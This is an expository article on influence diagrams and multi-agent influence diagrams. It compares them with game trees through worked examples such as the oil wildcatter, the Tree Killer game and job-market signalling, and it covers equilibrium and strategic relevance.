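# Influence diagrams for games: how they represent decisions and information, and where they fall short

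## What are influence diagrams and game trees?

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the choices someone has to make, the uncertain events that matter to those choices, and the payoffs that follow. Its arrows, or arcs, show how these depend on one another and what the person knows when making each choice. A game tree represents the same kind of problem by laying out every possible sequence of moves as a path from a root, where play begins, to a leaf, where it ends. Trees are older than influence diagrams. Game theorists took them from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), and *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) traces the decision tree, which has a single player, to the same book.

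Influence diagrams came out of a project that the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute took on in 1973 for the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The group had to model the political conflicts of the Persian Gulf and measure the value of the agency's information about them. The region offered too many scenarios for an ordinary decision tree, according to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006). In *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy credit Allen Miller with inventing the diagrams and Ronald Howard with naming them.

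At first the group wanted the diagrams mainly as an aid to building smaller trees. Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a progress report to the Pentagon's research agency, explained that large trees contain repeated portions and that analysts could solve complex problems only by finding and merging them, a step the group called coalescence. Howard and his colleague James Matheson brought the method to a wider public in a paper of the early 1980s, which a journal later reprinted as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. They presented the diagram as a description that a computer can process and that is also "easily understood by people in all walks of life".

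### Nodes, arcs and tables

An oval marks a chance node, a variable that the decision maker does not control, such as tomorrow's weather. A rectangle marks a decision node, with a list of options. A diamond marks a utility node, which gives a number for how good the outcome is. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the decision maker usually cares about their sum. The graph is directed and acyclic, meaning that its arcs have a direction and no path along them leads from a node back to itself. The parents of a node are the nodes with arcs into it.

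The meaning of an arc depends on the node it points to. An arc into a chance node represents probabilistic dependence. The modeller gives every chance node a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its values for each combination of its parents' values. Arcs into a utility node come from the variables that determine the payoff. An arc into a decision node is an information arc, which means the decision maker will know the value of the arc's source when choosing. The modeller leaves a decision node's table for the decision maker to fill in.

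A small example from an online textbook, artint.info's *Sequential Decisions*, has all of these. Someone hears a weather forecast and then decides whether to take an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.3. On a rainy day the forecast is "rainy" with probability 0.6, "cloudy" with 0.25 and "sunny" with 0.15; on a dry day the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Utility is 100 for a dry day without the umbrella, 20 for a dry day with it, 70 for a rainy day with it and 0 for a rainy day without it. Arcs run from Weather to Forecast, from Weather and Umbrella to Utility, and from Forecast to Umbrella. No arc runs from Weather to Umbrella, since the person cannot see the weather in advance.

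Shachter explains in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that the arcs into a decision show only what the person will have observed by then. People often read them as a list of what the decision "depends on", but everything in the diagram bears on a good decision. A path of arcs also doesn't give the order in which anyone learns things. Umbrella lies downstream of Weather, yet the person chooses without knowing the weather. The word "influence" is a little misleading too. According to an appendix from the publisher O'Reilly, Howard came to prefer "relevance" for arcs between uncertain events, because such an arc means that knowing about one event is relevant to knowing about the other.

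A decision context is one combination of values of the variables observed at a decision. The umbrella decision has three, one per forecast. A decision rule gives a probability for each option in each context, and a policy is a full set of decision rules, one for each decision the person makes. If the person never randomises, two options in three contexts make 2³ = 8 possible policies. To score a policy π, take every complete assignment ω of values to the variables, multiply its probability under the policy by its utility, and add up:

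EU(π) = Σ P(ω | π) × u(ω)

The probability of ω is the product of the matching entries in the chance nodes' tables and the decision rules. Never taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70. Taking it only when the forecast is "rainy" contributes 63 from dry days without it, 1.4 from dry days with it and 12.6 from wet days with it. The total of 77 is the highest of any policy.

When one person makes several decisions, analysts add the no-forgetting convention. The decisions have a fixed order, and the parents of each one include every earlier decision and everything observed before it. Most drawings omit the arcs this rule implies. The convention assumes perfect recall, meaning that a player remembers all of their own earlier choices and observations. Forgetful people and scattered teams do not satisfy this assumption.

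### A test before drilling

The best-known teaching example, from Howard Raiffa's *Decision Analysis* (1968), has two decisions in sequence. The numbers here come from Harvard's *The Oil Wildcatter*, a class exercise adapted from that book. A wildcatter, someone who drills for oil on unproven ground, holds an option on a site. Drilling loses $70,000 if the hole is dry, earns $50,000 if it is wet and earns $200,000 if it is soaking. Walking away earns nothing. The wildcatter can first pay $10,000 for a seismic test, which shows no underground structure (a bad sign), an open structure (middling) or a closed structure (very good). The table gives the probability of each combination of oil state and test result.

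| | No structure | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Wet | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| Soaking | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Total | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.240 | 1.000 |

A decision tree must show events in the order the wildcatter meets them: whether to test, the test result, whether to drill, and whether there is oil. The oil branches therefore need probabilities given the test result, which we get from Bayes' rule by dividing each column of the table by its total.

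| Result | Chance of result | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Expected profit from drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.41 | 0.732 | 0.220 | 0.049 | −$30,500 |
| Open | 0.35 | 0.429 | 0.343 | 0.229 | $32,900 |
| Closed | 0.24 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 | $87,500 |

The wildcatter solves the tree from the leaves backwards, averaging at each chance event and picking the best option at each decision. If the test shows no structure, the best choice is to walk away, which is worth $0; after either of the other results, it is to drill. Averaged over the results, the tested branch is worth 0.35 × 32,900 + 0.24 × 87,500, or about $32,500, which leaves $22,500 after paying for the test. Without the test, the best choice is to drill, which is worth 0.5 × (−70,000) + 0.3 × 50,000 + 0.2 × 200,000 = $20,000. So the wildcatter should buy the test and drill unless it shows no structure. If the test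 cost more than about $12,500, it would not be worth buying.

The influence diagram for the same problem has six nodes: the decisions Test and Drill, the chance nodes Oil and Result, and two utility nodes, one for the cost of the test and one for the profit from drilling. Oil and Test are the parents of Result, and Test and Result are the parents of Drill. Oil has no parents, so its table holds the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Result's table holds the probability of each seismic picture given the oil, for instance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a dry site. Result also needs a fourth value, "no result", which has probability 1 if the wildcatter skips the test.

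We solve the diagram by removing its nodes one at a time. Oil goes first, because the wildcatter doesn't know it at either decision. For every combination of Test, Result and Drill, we multiply the probability of the oil state, the probability of the result and the profit, and sum over the oil states. In thousands of dollars, these sums for drilling after a test are −12.5 for no structure, 11.5 for open and 21 for closed. Drilling without a test gives 20, and not drilling always gives 0. We then remove Drill by keeping the larger number in each case, which leaves 0, 11.5 and 21 after a test and 20 without one. Removing Result by summing gives 32.5 with a test and 20 without. Finally, we subtract the cost of the test and remove Test by taking the larger number, 22.5. A script on GeneNetwork's code server that builds and solves this diagram has the same optimum and policy.

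For some years analysts drew diagrams like this one and then converted them into trees to solve them. Scott Olmsted developed a direct method in a 1983 dissertation, and Ross Shachter gave it a sound mathematical basis in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), whose algorithm finds the best policy for any well-formed diagram. Its central step is arc reversal. To reverse the arc from Oil to Result, the algorithm multiplies the two nodes' probability tables, sums out Oil to get a new table for Result, and divides the product by that table to get a new table for Oil given Result. Each node also inherits the other's parents. Reversal is allowed only if no other directed path leads from the first node to the second, because otherwise it would create a loop. After the reversal, the algorithm can remove Oil by averaging over it.

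These are the same calculations that the tree needed beforehand, done inside the diagram on small tables. For a medical problem with one decision and three chance variables, Shenoy counted 59 arithmetic operations for the tree and 49 for arc reversal. Unlike the node-by-node method above, which never divides, arc reversal still wastes some work dividing by numbers that it later multiplies back in.

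Utility need not equal money. The wildcatter in the Harvard exercise has $100,000 in the bank and would only just accept an even bet of losing all of it against winning $300,000. This person values an even chance of gaining $300,000 or nothing at a sure $100,000, and would pay up to $60,000 to avoid an even chance of ruin. If ruin has a utility of 0 and gaining $300,000 has a utility of 1, these preferences give the status quo a utility of 0.5, a gain of $100,000 a utility of 0.75 and a loss of $60,000 a utility of 0.25. With straight lines between these five points, the expected utility is 0.456 for drilling without a test, 0.495 for the best plan that starts with a test, and 0.5 for doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore the best choice for this cautious wildcatter, but the margin is so small that a slightly different curve through the same points could reverse the advice.

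Analysts adopted influence diagrams partly because they are compact. The wildcatter's tree has only 16 paths, but each new two-valued variable can double that number, so a problem with 50 such variables would have about 10¹⁵ paths, while the diagram gains only one node per variable. The diagrams also let experts state probabilities in the direction they understand. A geologist can estimate how often dry ground looks unpromising on a seismograph far more easily than how often unpromising ground turns out to be dry, and a doctor knows how often a disease produces a symptom. According to the 2006 *Comment*, the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other, though the group had not set out to achieve this. Bielza and colleagues note that medical researchers adopted the diagrams slowly and mostly stayed with trees, which work better when different events lead to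 quite different continuations.

### What the missing arcs mean

Leaving out arcs keeps a diagram small. Each missing arc represents an independence, so the modeller has fewer numbers to supply. Judea Pearl (2005) writes in *Influence Diagrams–Historical and Personal Perspectives* that the original diagrams lacked a formal basis for these independences. Computer scientists working on Bayesian networks, which are influence diagrams with only chance nodes, provided one in the 1980s with a criterion called d-separation, which is based on three patterns of three nodes.

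In a chain A → B → C, A and C are dependent until someone observes B. In Shenoy's medical problem, the chain runs from a disease to a pathological state to a symptom. The disease has a prior probability of 0.10, and seeing the symptom raises it to about 0.195. But if a doctor knows that the patient has the pathological state, the probability of disease is 0.372 whether or not the symptom appears, because the symptom is evidence about the disease only through the state.

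In a fork, A ← B → C, the two outer variables share a cause. They are dependent while the cause is unknown and independent once it is known. Shachter gives the example of competitive bidding, in which all the bids are noisy estimates of a contract's underlying value. Rivals' bids therefore carry information about that value, and winning an auction is a sign of having overestimated it. For years, the accepted model implicitly assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about the value from its rivals' bids. Oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the mistake in 1971.

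In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, the two causes start out independent, and observing their common effect makes them dependent. Suppose a player flips two fair coins and wins a prize if they match. Seeing one coin gives a spectator no information about the other, unless the spectator knows that the player won, in which case it reveals the other. The dependence is weaker when a visitor starts sneezing at a friend's house, fears a cold, and then notices scratched furniture. The scratches make a cat likely, which could explain the sneezing, so a cold becomes less likely.

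The general rule combines these patterns. Take a set K of observed variables and any path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arcs. K blocks the path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in K, or a collider whose middle node and descendants are all outside K. If K blocks every path between two nodes, they are d-separated given K, and therefore independent given K whatever the numbers in the tables. An algorithm called Bayes-Ball checks this in time proportional to the size of the graph. It also identifies the observations that can matter to a decision, so the decision maker can ignore the rest.

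An arc permits dependence but does not guarantee it. In the coin game, the first spin has an arc into the prize, but knowing only that spin leaves the chance of winning at one half. Different graphs can also imply the same independences. Shachter compares a fork, in which a car's fuel tank determines both the gauge reading and the success of a trip, with a chain that runs from gauge to tank to trip. Passive observation cannot distinguish the two. But if the gauge becomes a decision node, meaning that someone sets the needle by hand, the chain wrongly implies that moving the needle fills the tank. Arcs out of a decision must therefore represent causal effects.

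### Game trees, strategies and equilibrium

A game tree extends the decision tree to several players. Each branching point belongs to one player or to chance, each branch is a move, and each leaf lists a payoff for every player. Information sets represent what players know by grouping points that the player to move cannot tell apart. All the points in a set must offer the same options, because otherwise the player could use the difference to tell them apart.

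In a simple game, Ana hides a coin in her left or right hand, and Ben then guesses which. She pays him $1 if he correctly guesses left, $3 if he correctly guesses right, and nothing if he is wrong. The game tree has two branches for Ana, two for Ben after each of hers, and four leaves. Ben's two decision points form a single information set if he cannot see where the coin is, and two separate information sets if he can.

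A pure strategy names one option at every information set a player has. With open hands Ben has two information sets and so four pure strategies, among them "always say left" and "say what I see". A mixed strategy picks a pure strategy at random, once, before play starts. A behavioural strategy instead randomises separately at each information set, so it is the same as a policy in an influence diagram, with information sets corresponding to decision contexts. Suppose Ben tosses a fair coin before the game to choose between "always say left" and "always say right". He will say left half the time after either of Ana's moves, as if he had tossed the coin after seeing her hands. More generally, Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that produces the same distribution over outcomes.

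A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against the others' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. With open hands, Ben says what he sees, so Ana uses her left hand and pays $1. With closed hands, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because Ana would avoid the hand Ben guesses and Ben would guess the hand she uses. If Ana uses her left hand with probability p, Ben expects p from guessing left and 3(1 − p) from guessing right. He is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives p = 3/4. By the same calculation for Ana, Ben guesses left with probability 3/4. Ana's expected payment is then $0.75, so closing her hands saves her $0.25.

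Nash equilibrium has a known weakness. It limits choices at points that play never reaches only as far as needed to deter other players from changing strategy. With open hands, Ana never uses her right hand in equilibrium, so Ben's plan for that hand doesn't affect what he earns. He could plan to say "right" only half the time on seeing the coin there, and the two strategies would still be an equilibrium, since Ana would still expect to lose $1.50 if she switched hands. Any probability of at least one third is enough to deter her.

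### Two kinds of asymmetry

Asymmetric information means that the players know different things. Suppose the owner of the drilling site has seen the seismic result and offers the site to a buyer who has not. The owner has a separate information set for each result. The buyer has one set covering all three results and must consider why the owner is willing to sell. The game still has a regular structure, because every play consists of a result, an offer, a reply and an amount of oil, in that order.

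An asymmetric decision problem is one in which the events, the options or the order of moves depend on what happened earlier. The wildcatter's problem is asymmetric in this sense, even though it has only one player and so no differences in what players know. The wildcatter gets a seismic result only by buying the test, and learns how much oil there is only by drilling. The tree therefore has 16 paths, whereas the diagram's four variables allow 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations, counting the artificial "no result" value. Most of these combinations either cannot happen or differ only in the amount of oil that goes undiscovered.

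## How can one diagram hold several decision makers?

In the wildcatter's influence diagram, one person makes every decision and receives every payoff. If the wildcatter tries to sell the site, the diagram must also represent the buyer's choice. The simplest way is to add a chance node with a table of the wildcatter's estimates of how likely the buyer is to accept each price. But a buyer who suspects that the wildcatter sells only after bad test results will accept less often, so no fixed table is correct for every policy the wildcatter might follow.

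Vonk, Kononova and colleagues (2026) built two versions of a model in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling*. In both, a defending state picks one of five countermeasures against a cyber attack on its infrastructure, and a hostile state responds. In the first version, the response is a chance node, and its table holds estimates of how far each countermeasure would deter an attack. In the second, the response is a decision node belonging to the attacker, who also has a payoff. The arc from countermeasure to response represents probabilistic dependence in the first version, but in the second it is an information arc, because the attacker sees the countermeasure before choosing.

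The second version is a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID. Ross Shachter raised the possibility of diagrams with several decision makers in 1986, but little came of it until *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) gave the definition that later work has adopted. A longer journal article by Koller and Milch (2003) has the same title.

### Players, decision rules and expected utility

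In a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), every decision node and utility node belongs to one player, usually marked by colour, while chance nodes belong to nobody. The graph is still directed and acyclic, and no arcs leave a utility node. An information arc gives information only to the player who owns the decision it enters, and it may start at another player's decision. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, use "diagram" only for the bare graph and call the graph with its tables an influence model, but most authors use "diagram" for both.

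A player's utility nodes add up, so a diagram can easily include payoffs that arrive over time. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that a team plays over many rounds by giving each round a chance node for the state of play, a decision node for each team member and utility nodes for the round's reward.

A decision rule has exactly the same form as the conditional probability table of a chance node. Once a player has fixed the rule for a decision, we can treat that decision as a chance node with the rule as its table. A policy profile contains one policy for each player. If we fix a whole profile π, no open decisions remain and the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, which gives a probability for every combination of values. The expected utility of player i is then

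EUᵢ(π) = Σ_U Σ_pa U(pa) × P(pa | π)

Here U runs over player i's utility nodes, and pa runs over the combinations of values that the parents of U can take. U(pa) is the payoff for such a combination, and P(pa | π) is its probability in the network. All players share the same network, and so the same probabilities, and differ only in which utility nodes they add up.

A Nash equilibrium of a MAID is a policy profile in which every policy is a best response to the others. The definition assumes that all the players accept the same probability tables, so MAIDs cannot in general represent players with different beliefs about the game, as Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*.

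### Alice, Bob and the poisoned tree

Koller and Milch introduce multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) with a story about two neighbours. Alice is considering building a patio, which would be worth more to her if she had a clear view of the ocean. A tree in Bob's yard blocks the view, and she considers poisoning it. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay a tree doctor to improve its chances of surviving the winter. Alice must decide about the patio before the weather turns cold. By then she knows whether a doctor has come, but she can't observe the tree's health directly. Liu and colleagues, who retell the story, mention that poisoning the tree also takes Alice some effort.

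Alice owns two decision nodes, PoisonTree and BuildPatio, and Bob owns one, TreeDoctor. The chance nodes are TreeSick and TreeDead. Alice has two utility nodes, one for her effort and one for the patio and its view. Bob also has two, one for the doctor's fee and one for the tree.

Three of the diagram's eleven arcs represent the biology. PoisonTree has an arc into TreeSick because poison makes sickness more likely. TreeSick and TreeDoctor both have arcs into TreeDead because the tree's survival depends on its health and treatment. PoisonTree has no arc into TreeDead, so the poison can kill the tree only by making it sick.

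Three other arcs are information arcs. The arc from TreeSick to TreeDoctor means that Bob sees the tree's condition before he decides whether to call for help. The arcs from TreeDoctor and PoisonTree to BuildPatio mean that Alice knows whether the doctor came and remembers whether she poisoned the tree. There is no arc from PoisonTree to TreeDoctor, because Bob doesn't know about the poison, and none from TreeSick to BuildPatio, because Alice doesn't know the tree's condition.

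The remaining five arcs lead to payoffs. Alice's effort depends on PoisonTree, and the value of her patio depends on BuildPatio and TreeDead. Bob's fee depends on TreeDoctor, and his enjoyment of the tree depends on TreeDead. No arc runs from BuildPatio to Bob's utility nodes, so he doesn't care about the patio itself.

To illustrate the formula, suppose a poisoned tree falls sick with probability 0.8 and an unpoisoned one with probability 0.1. Healthy trees always survive the winter. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9 if untreated and 0.4 if the doctor treats it. Poisoning costs Alice 5. The patio is worth 50 to her if the tree dies and −10 if it survives, because a surviving tree leaves her paying for a patio without a view. The doctor charges Bob 10, and losing the tree costs him 40.

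In one profile, Alice poisons the tree but builds the patio only if the doctor comes, and Bob calls the doctor only if the tree is sick. The tree then dies and Alice has a patio with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the tree survives and she has one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Her patio node contributes 0.32 × 50 − 0.48 × 10 = 11.2 and her effort node contributes −5, for a total of 6.2. Bob expects to pay 8 in fees and lose 12.8 from the tree's death, for a total of −20.8.

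This profile is a Nash equilibrium. When the tree is sick, the doctor's fee of 10 reduces Bob's expected loss from 36 to 16, and when it is healthy, calling the doctor would waste money. If Alice left the tree alone but otherwise kept to her plan, she would expect only 1.4. If she poisoned it and built the patio whether or not the doctor came, she would expect 4.2. Waiting to see whether the doctor comes helps her because Bob calls one only when the tree is sick, so a visit raises her estimate of the probability that the tree will die from 0.32 to 0.4, even though the treatment makes death less likely.

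### Hidden information as a missing arc

In Ana and Ben's coin game, the diagrams for open and closed hands differ only in the arc from Ana's decision to Ben's, which is present only when hands are open. The corresponding game trees differ in Ben's information sets.

Hammond and colleagues make the same comparison for a richer game, based on Michael Spence's 1973 work on job market signalling. A worker is by nature either hard-working or lazy, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university, which is harder for a lazy one. A company then offers the worker a job or rejects the application, a decision their version leaves to a hiring algorithm. The company can see whether the worker has a degree but not the worker's temperament, which is the only thing it cares about in a new employee.

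In the game tree, a chance event at the root determines the worker's type. The worker then has two decision points, one per type, and the company has four, one for each combination of type and education. The company's four points form two information sets, one for graduates of both types and one for non-graduates of both types.

In the MAID, the company has one decision node, Hire, with one parent, University. Hire's two decision contexts, "degree" and "no degree", correspond to the two information sets in the tree. The worker's type is a chance node with an arc into University but none into Hire, because the company doesn't know the type when it decides. University also has no arc into the company's utility node, so a degree has no value in itself to the company. A reader of the tree could discover this only by comparing the payoffs at its eight leaves.

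Suppose 40% of workers are hard-working. Getting a job raises any worker's payoff by 5, and going to university lowers it by 2 for a hard-working person and 6 for a lazy one. The company gains 10 by hiring a hard-working person, loses 10 by hiring a lazy one and gets 0 by rejecting the applicant. If it had to treat all applicants alike, it would reject everyone, because hiring them all would give it an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 per applicant.

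In one equilibrium, hard-working people go to university, lazy people don't, and the company hires only graduates. A hard-working person gets 5 − 2 = 3 by studying and 0 otherwise, so they study. A lazy person would get 5 − 6 = −1 by studying, so they don't. The company then knows that all graduates are hard-working and everyone else is lazy, so hiring only graduates is its best choice. Before the worker's type is known, the worker's expected utility is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and the company's is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

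Without an arc from Type to Hire, the company can still learn about the worker's type through University, which is a child of Type and a parent of Hire. But this lowers the worker's expected utility, because hard-working people need a degree to be recognised. If we add the arc, the company can recognise them without one. The worker's expected utility rises to 0.4 × 5 = 2, while the company's stays at 4.

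What the company can learn also depends on the payoffs. Suppose university costs a lazy person only 3. Lazy workers would now gain 2 by imitating the hard-working ones, so the first equilibrium disappears. In a new equilibrium, all hard-working workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university. Half of all graduates are then lazy, so the company breaks even on hiring a graduate and is willing to hire one with probability 0.6. A degree therefore gives a lazy worker an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3, which equals its cost, so lazy workers are willing to randomise too. The company rejects non-graduates, who are all lazy. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 0, although the diagram has the same arcs as before.

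Both sets of payoffs also allow a Nash equilibrium in which nobody studies and the company rejects everyone. The company loses nothing by planning to reject graduates, because there are none. Nash equilibrium has this weakness in the MAID just as it does in the game tree.

### Converting a diagram into a tree

Koller and Milch give a procedure for turning any MAID into a game tree, which they adapted from Judea Pearl's procedure for single-player diagrams. For the Tree Killer game, it works as follows.

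1. **Choose and order the variables.** The tree needs every decision and every variable that someone observes before deciding. That leaves out TreeDead, because nobody learns whether the tree has died until all the decisions are over. Then put the variables in an order in which each comes after its ancestors in the diagram. Here the only such order is PoisonTree, TreeSick, TreeDoctor, BuildPatio.
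2. **Split on each variable in turn.** Each variable gets its own level of the tree, with one branch for each of its values. Four two-valued variables make 16 leaves. Label every point with the values on the path that leads to it.
3. **Form the information sets.** Two points for the same decision go into one set if their labels agree on the parents of that decision. Bob has four points, one for each combination of poison and sickness. He observes only the sickness, so they form two sets of two. Alice has eight points for BuildPatio, which form four sets of two, and the two points in each set differ only in whether the tree is sick.
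4. **Work out the chance probabilities.** At each chance point, calculate the probability of each branch given the point's label. For TreeSick these are the entries in its table, 0.8 after poisoning and 0.1 otherwise.
5. **Work out the payoffs.** At each leaf, average over the variables that the tree leaves out. If Alice has poisoned the tree, it is sick, the doctor has come and she has built the patio, her payoff is −5 + 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 9, and Bob's is −10 − 0.4 × 40 = −26.

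One MAID can correspond to several trees, because a tree has to put one player first even if the order makes no difference to the game. With closed hands, no arc connects Ana's decision and Ben's, so the tree can start with either. The tree's information sets can also look far more complicated than the diagram. Crowley (2004), in *Putting MAIDs in Context*, traces this to the parents of a decision, which may lie at very different heights in the tree.

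Step 4 takes more work if an observed variable depends on one that the tree leaves out. In the wildcatter's problem, the seismic result depends on the oil, which nobody sees before drilling, so the modeller has to sum over the oil states.

Such calculations take place in a Bayesian network, and a MAID becomes one only when every decision has a rule. Koller and Milch show that the chance probabilities don't depend on which rules the modeller picks, as long as the rules give every option positive probability. At any chance point in the tree, the label already contains the option chosen at each decision above it and everything the player knew when choosing, so the rule behind the choice adds no information. Decisions below the chance point come later in the order, so they cannot be ancestors of the chance variable, and the label contains nothing about them or their consequences.

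The tree and the diagram then describe the same game. Each information set corresponds to one decision context, so the players can follow the same policies in both. Multiplying the probabilities along a path, including those from the players' rules, gives the probability that the Bayesian network assigns to the leaf's label. Each player's payoff at the leaf is their average utility given that label, so summing probability times payoff over all the leaves gives the same expected utility as the MAID formula.

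In the Tree Killer equilibrium, only two leaves of the game tree have positive probability. With probability 0.8, the tree falls sick, the doctor comes and Alice builds, which gives Alice 9 and Bob −26. With probability 0.2, the tree stays healthy, nobody calls a doctor and Alice doesn't build, which gives Alice −5 and Bob 0. The expected payoffs are 6.2 for Alice and −20.8 for Bob, as before.

Since this holds for every policy profile, a switch of policy that benefits a player in the tree benefits them equally in the diagram, so the two have the same Nash equilibria. Hammond and colleagues prove this for conversions in both directions. Converting a tree to a diagram can create decision contexts that no play ever reaches, and the proof ignores differences between policies in those contexts. They prove the same for trembling-hand perfect equilibria, a stricter kind in which each policy must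 stay a best response when the other players occasionally make mistakes.

### How much smaller the diagram is

Koller and Milch illustrate the saving in size with a road that workers are building from north to south through empty land. Each of n people owns a plot on one side of the road or the other, and decides what to build there when the road reaches it. The owner's payoff depends on what they build, on private information about what the land suits, and on what is built immediately to the north, immediately to the south and across the road. The owner can see the two plots just to the north, one on each side of the road, but nothing further north. The plots across the road and to the south are still empty.

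For a road with n plots, the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) has one chance node, one decision node and one utility node per plot. Each decision has at most three parents, however long the road is, so the diagram grows linearly with n. The game tree must branch on all n decisions and all n pieces of private information, because each owner observes their own. With three kinds of building and three kinds of land, it has 3²ⁿ leaves.

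The middle column of the table below shows how many numbers a modeller has to supply for the diagram. Each plot needs 3 probabilities for the private information and a payoff for every combination of the things its owner cares about. There are 81 combinations for a plot at either end of the road and 243 for any other plot.

| Plots | Numbers in the diagram | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 336 | 6,561 |
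| 10 | 1,812 | about 3.5 billion |
| 20 | 4,272 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Two more plots add 492 numbers to the diagram and multiply the leaves of the tree by 81.

The road game stays compact because each owner sees little and cares about few neighbours. A table grows exponentially with the number of parents, so a diagram with many arcs into each node loses much of its advantage. If owners could see every plot to the north, the last ones on a road with 20 plots would each need a decision rule covering 3¹⁹ contexts, more than a billion.

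Crowley gives an example of a game whose influence diagram is much smaller than its tree, though the saving is less than Crowley calculates. Three drivers race over three rounds. In each round, every driver picks one of three cars, with private information about which car suits them, and the finishing order depends on all their choices. A car that also ran in the previous round has a slight advantage because its tyres are warm. The tree has 3¹⁸ leaves, nearly 400 million. Crowley counts 459 table entries in the diagram, but this multiplies three by the number of parents instead of raising three to that power. The correct count for the same tables is 5,184, still far fewer than the number of leaves in the tree.

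The correction matters more for how the diagram grows. Each driver's result depends on what every driver does, so each extra driver triples the size of the payoff tables, whereas Crowley calculates that the diagram's size is proportional to the number of rounds and the square of the number of drivers. Only extra rounds add little to the size. Koller and Milch acknowledge that if a game branches unevenly, a simple MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree.

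## What does the diagram reveal that the game tree hides?

In the Tree Killer game, Alice needs some idea of what Bob does about sick trees to decide sensibly whether to poison the tree, but Bob can choose well without thinking about Alice. Poison affects the tree only through the sickness he can see, so her plans have no bearing on whether the doctor is worth the fee. The diagram's arcs alone show this. In the game tree, Bob's information sets span both of Alice's branches, so he seems to have to guess what she did. The reader has to compare the payoffs on the two branches to see that the guess is irrelevant.

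Koller and Milch express the difference with a relation between decisions. Decision A relies on decision B, and B is strategically relevant to A, if in some policy profile changing only the rule at B makes an optimal rule for A no longer optimal. A rule for A is optimal if A's owner cannot do better by changing it while every other rule, including the owner's own, stays fixed.

Suppose Alice plans to build the patio only if the doctor comes. If Bob calls the doctor whenever the tree is sick, poisoning is worth 6.2 to her and leaving the tree alone is worth 1.4. If Bob never calls a doctor, she never builds, and poisoning leaves her 5 worse off. Her best choice depends on Bob's rule, so PoisonTree relies on TreeDoctor. TreeDoctor does not rely on PoisonTree, because calling the doctor to a sick tree leaves Bob 10 better off on average after the fee, whatever Alice's rule is.

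Taken literally, this definition counts too many cases as reliance. In the coin game with open hands, if Ana always uses her left hand, "always say left" is an optimal rule for Ben, and it stops being optimal if she switches to her right. Ben therefore relies on Ana's rule under the definition, even though he can see the coin. Hammond and colleagues use a version, which they credit to the 2003 article, with a clause about contexts that never arise. For the clause to solve the problem, A must rely on B only if the rule is not optimal under the second profile and neither is any rule that agrees with it in the contexts that can occur under the first. "Say what I see" agrees with "always say left" whenever the coin is on the left, and it is optimal under both profiles, so Ben no longer counts as relying on Ana. As Hammond and colleagues print the clause, it refers to contexts that can occur under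 the second profile, which would change nothing, because rules that agree in every context that can occur under a profile earn the same under it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), which applies the idea to causal models with a single decision maker, still gives the definition without the clause.

### A test that needs only the arcs

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing infinitely many policy profiles. Koller and Milch replace it with a test on paths in the diagram, which they call s-reachability. To test whether A relies on B, they add a new parent to B whose values are the possible rules for B. They then treat A and all of its parents as observed, since A's owner knows their values after choosing an option. B is s-reachable from A if an open path, one that the observed nodes do not block, leads from the new node to a utility node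 that belongs to A's owner and lies downstream of A. The owner's other utility nodes don't count, because the choice at A cannot affect them.

With open hands, Ben sees Ana's decision before he guesses, so her decision is the only parent of his. We can test whether he relies on her decision rule by adding a node R with an arc into her decision. Her decision is the middle of a chain on every path from R to Ben's payoff, and because Ben observes it, all of those paths are blocked and he does not rely on her rule. To test whether Ana relies on Ben's rule, we draw the arc from R into his decision instead. Ana observes nothing before she hides the coin, so the path from R through Ben's guess to her payoff is open, and she does rely on his rule.

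When the hands are closed, Ben no longer observes Ana's choice, so the diagram has no arc between the two decisions. The path from her rule to his payoff is then open too, and each player relies on the other. This is why each player's equilibrium probability came from the other's payoffs.

Suppose the hands stay closed, but a friend pays Ben's winnings and Ana cares only about which hand is more comfortable. Her payoff no longer has an arc from Ben's guess, so no open path leads from his rule to her payoff. Ben still relies on Ana, but she doesn't rely on him. They move simultaneously in this version too, so the timing of moves doesn't determine who has to anticipate whom.

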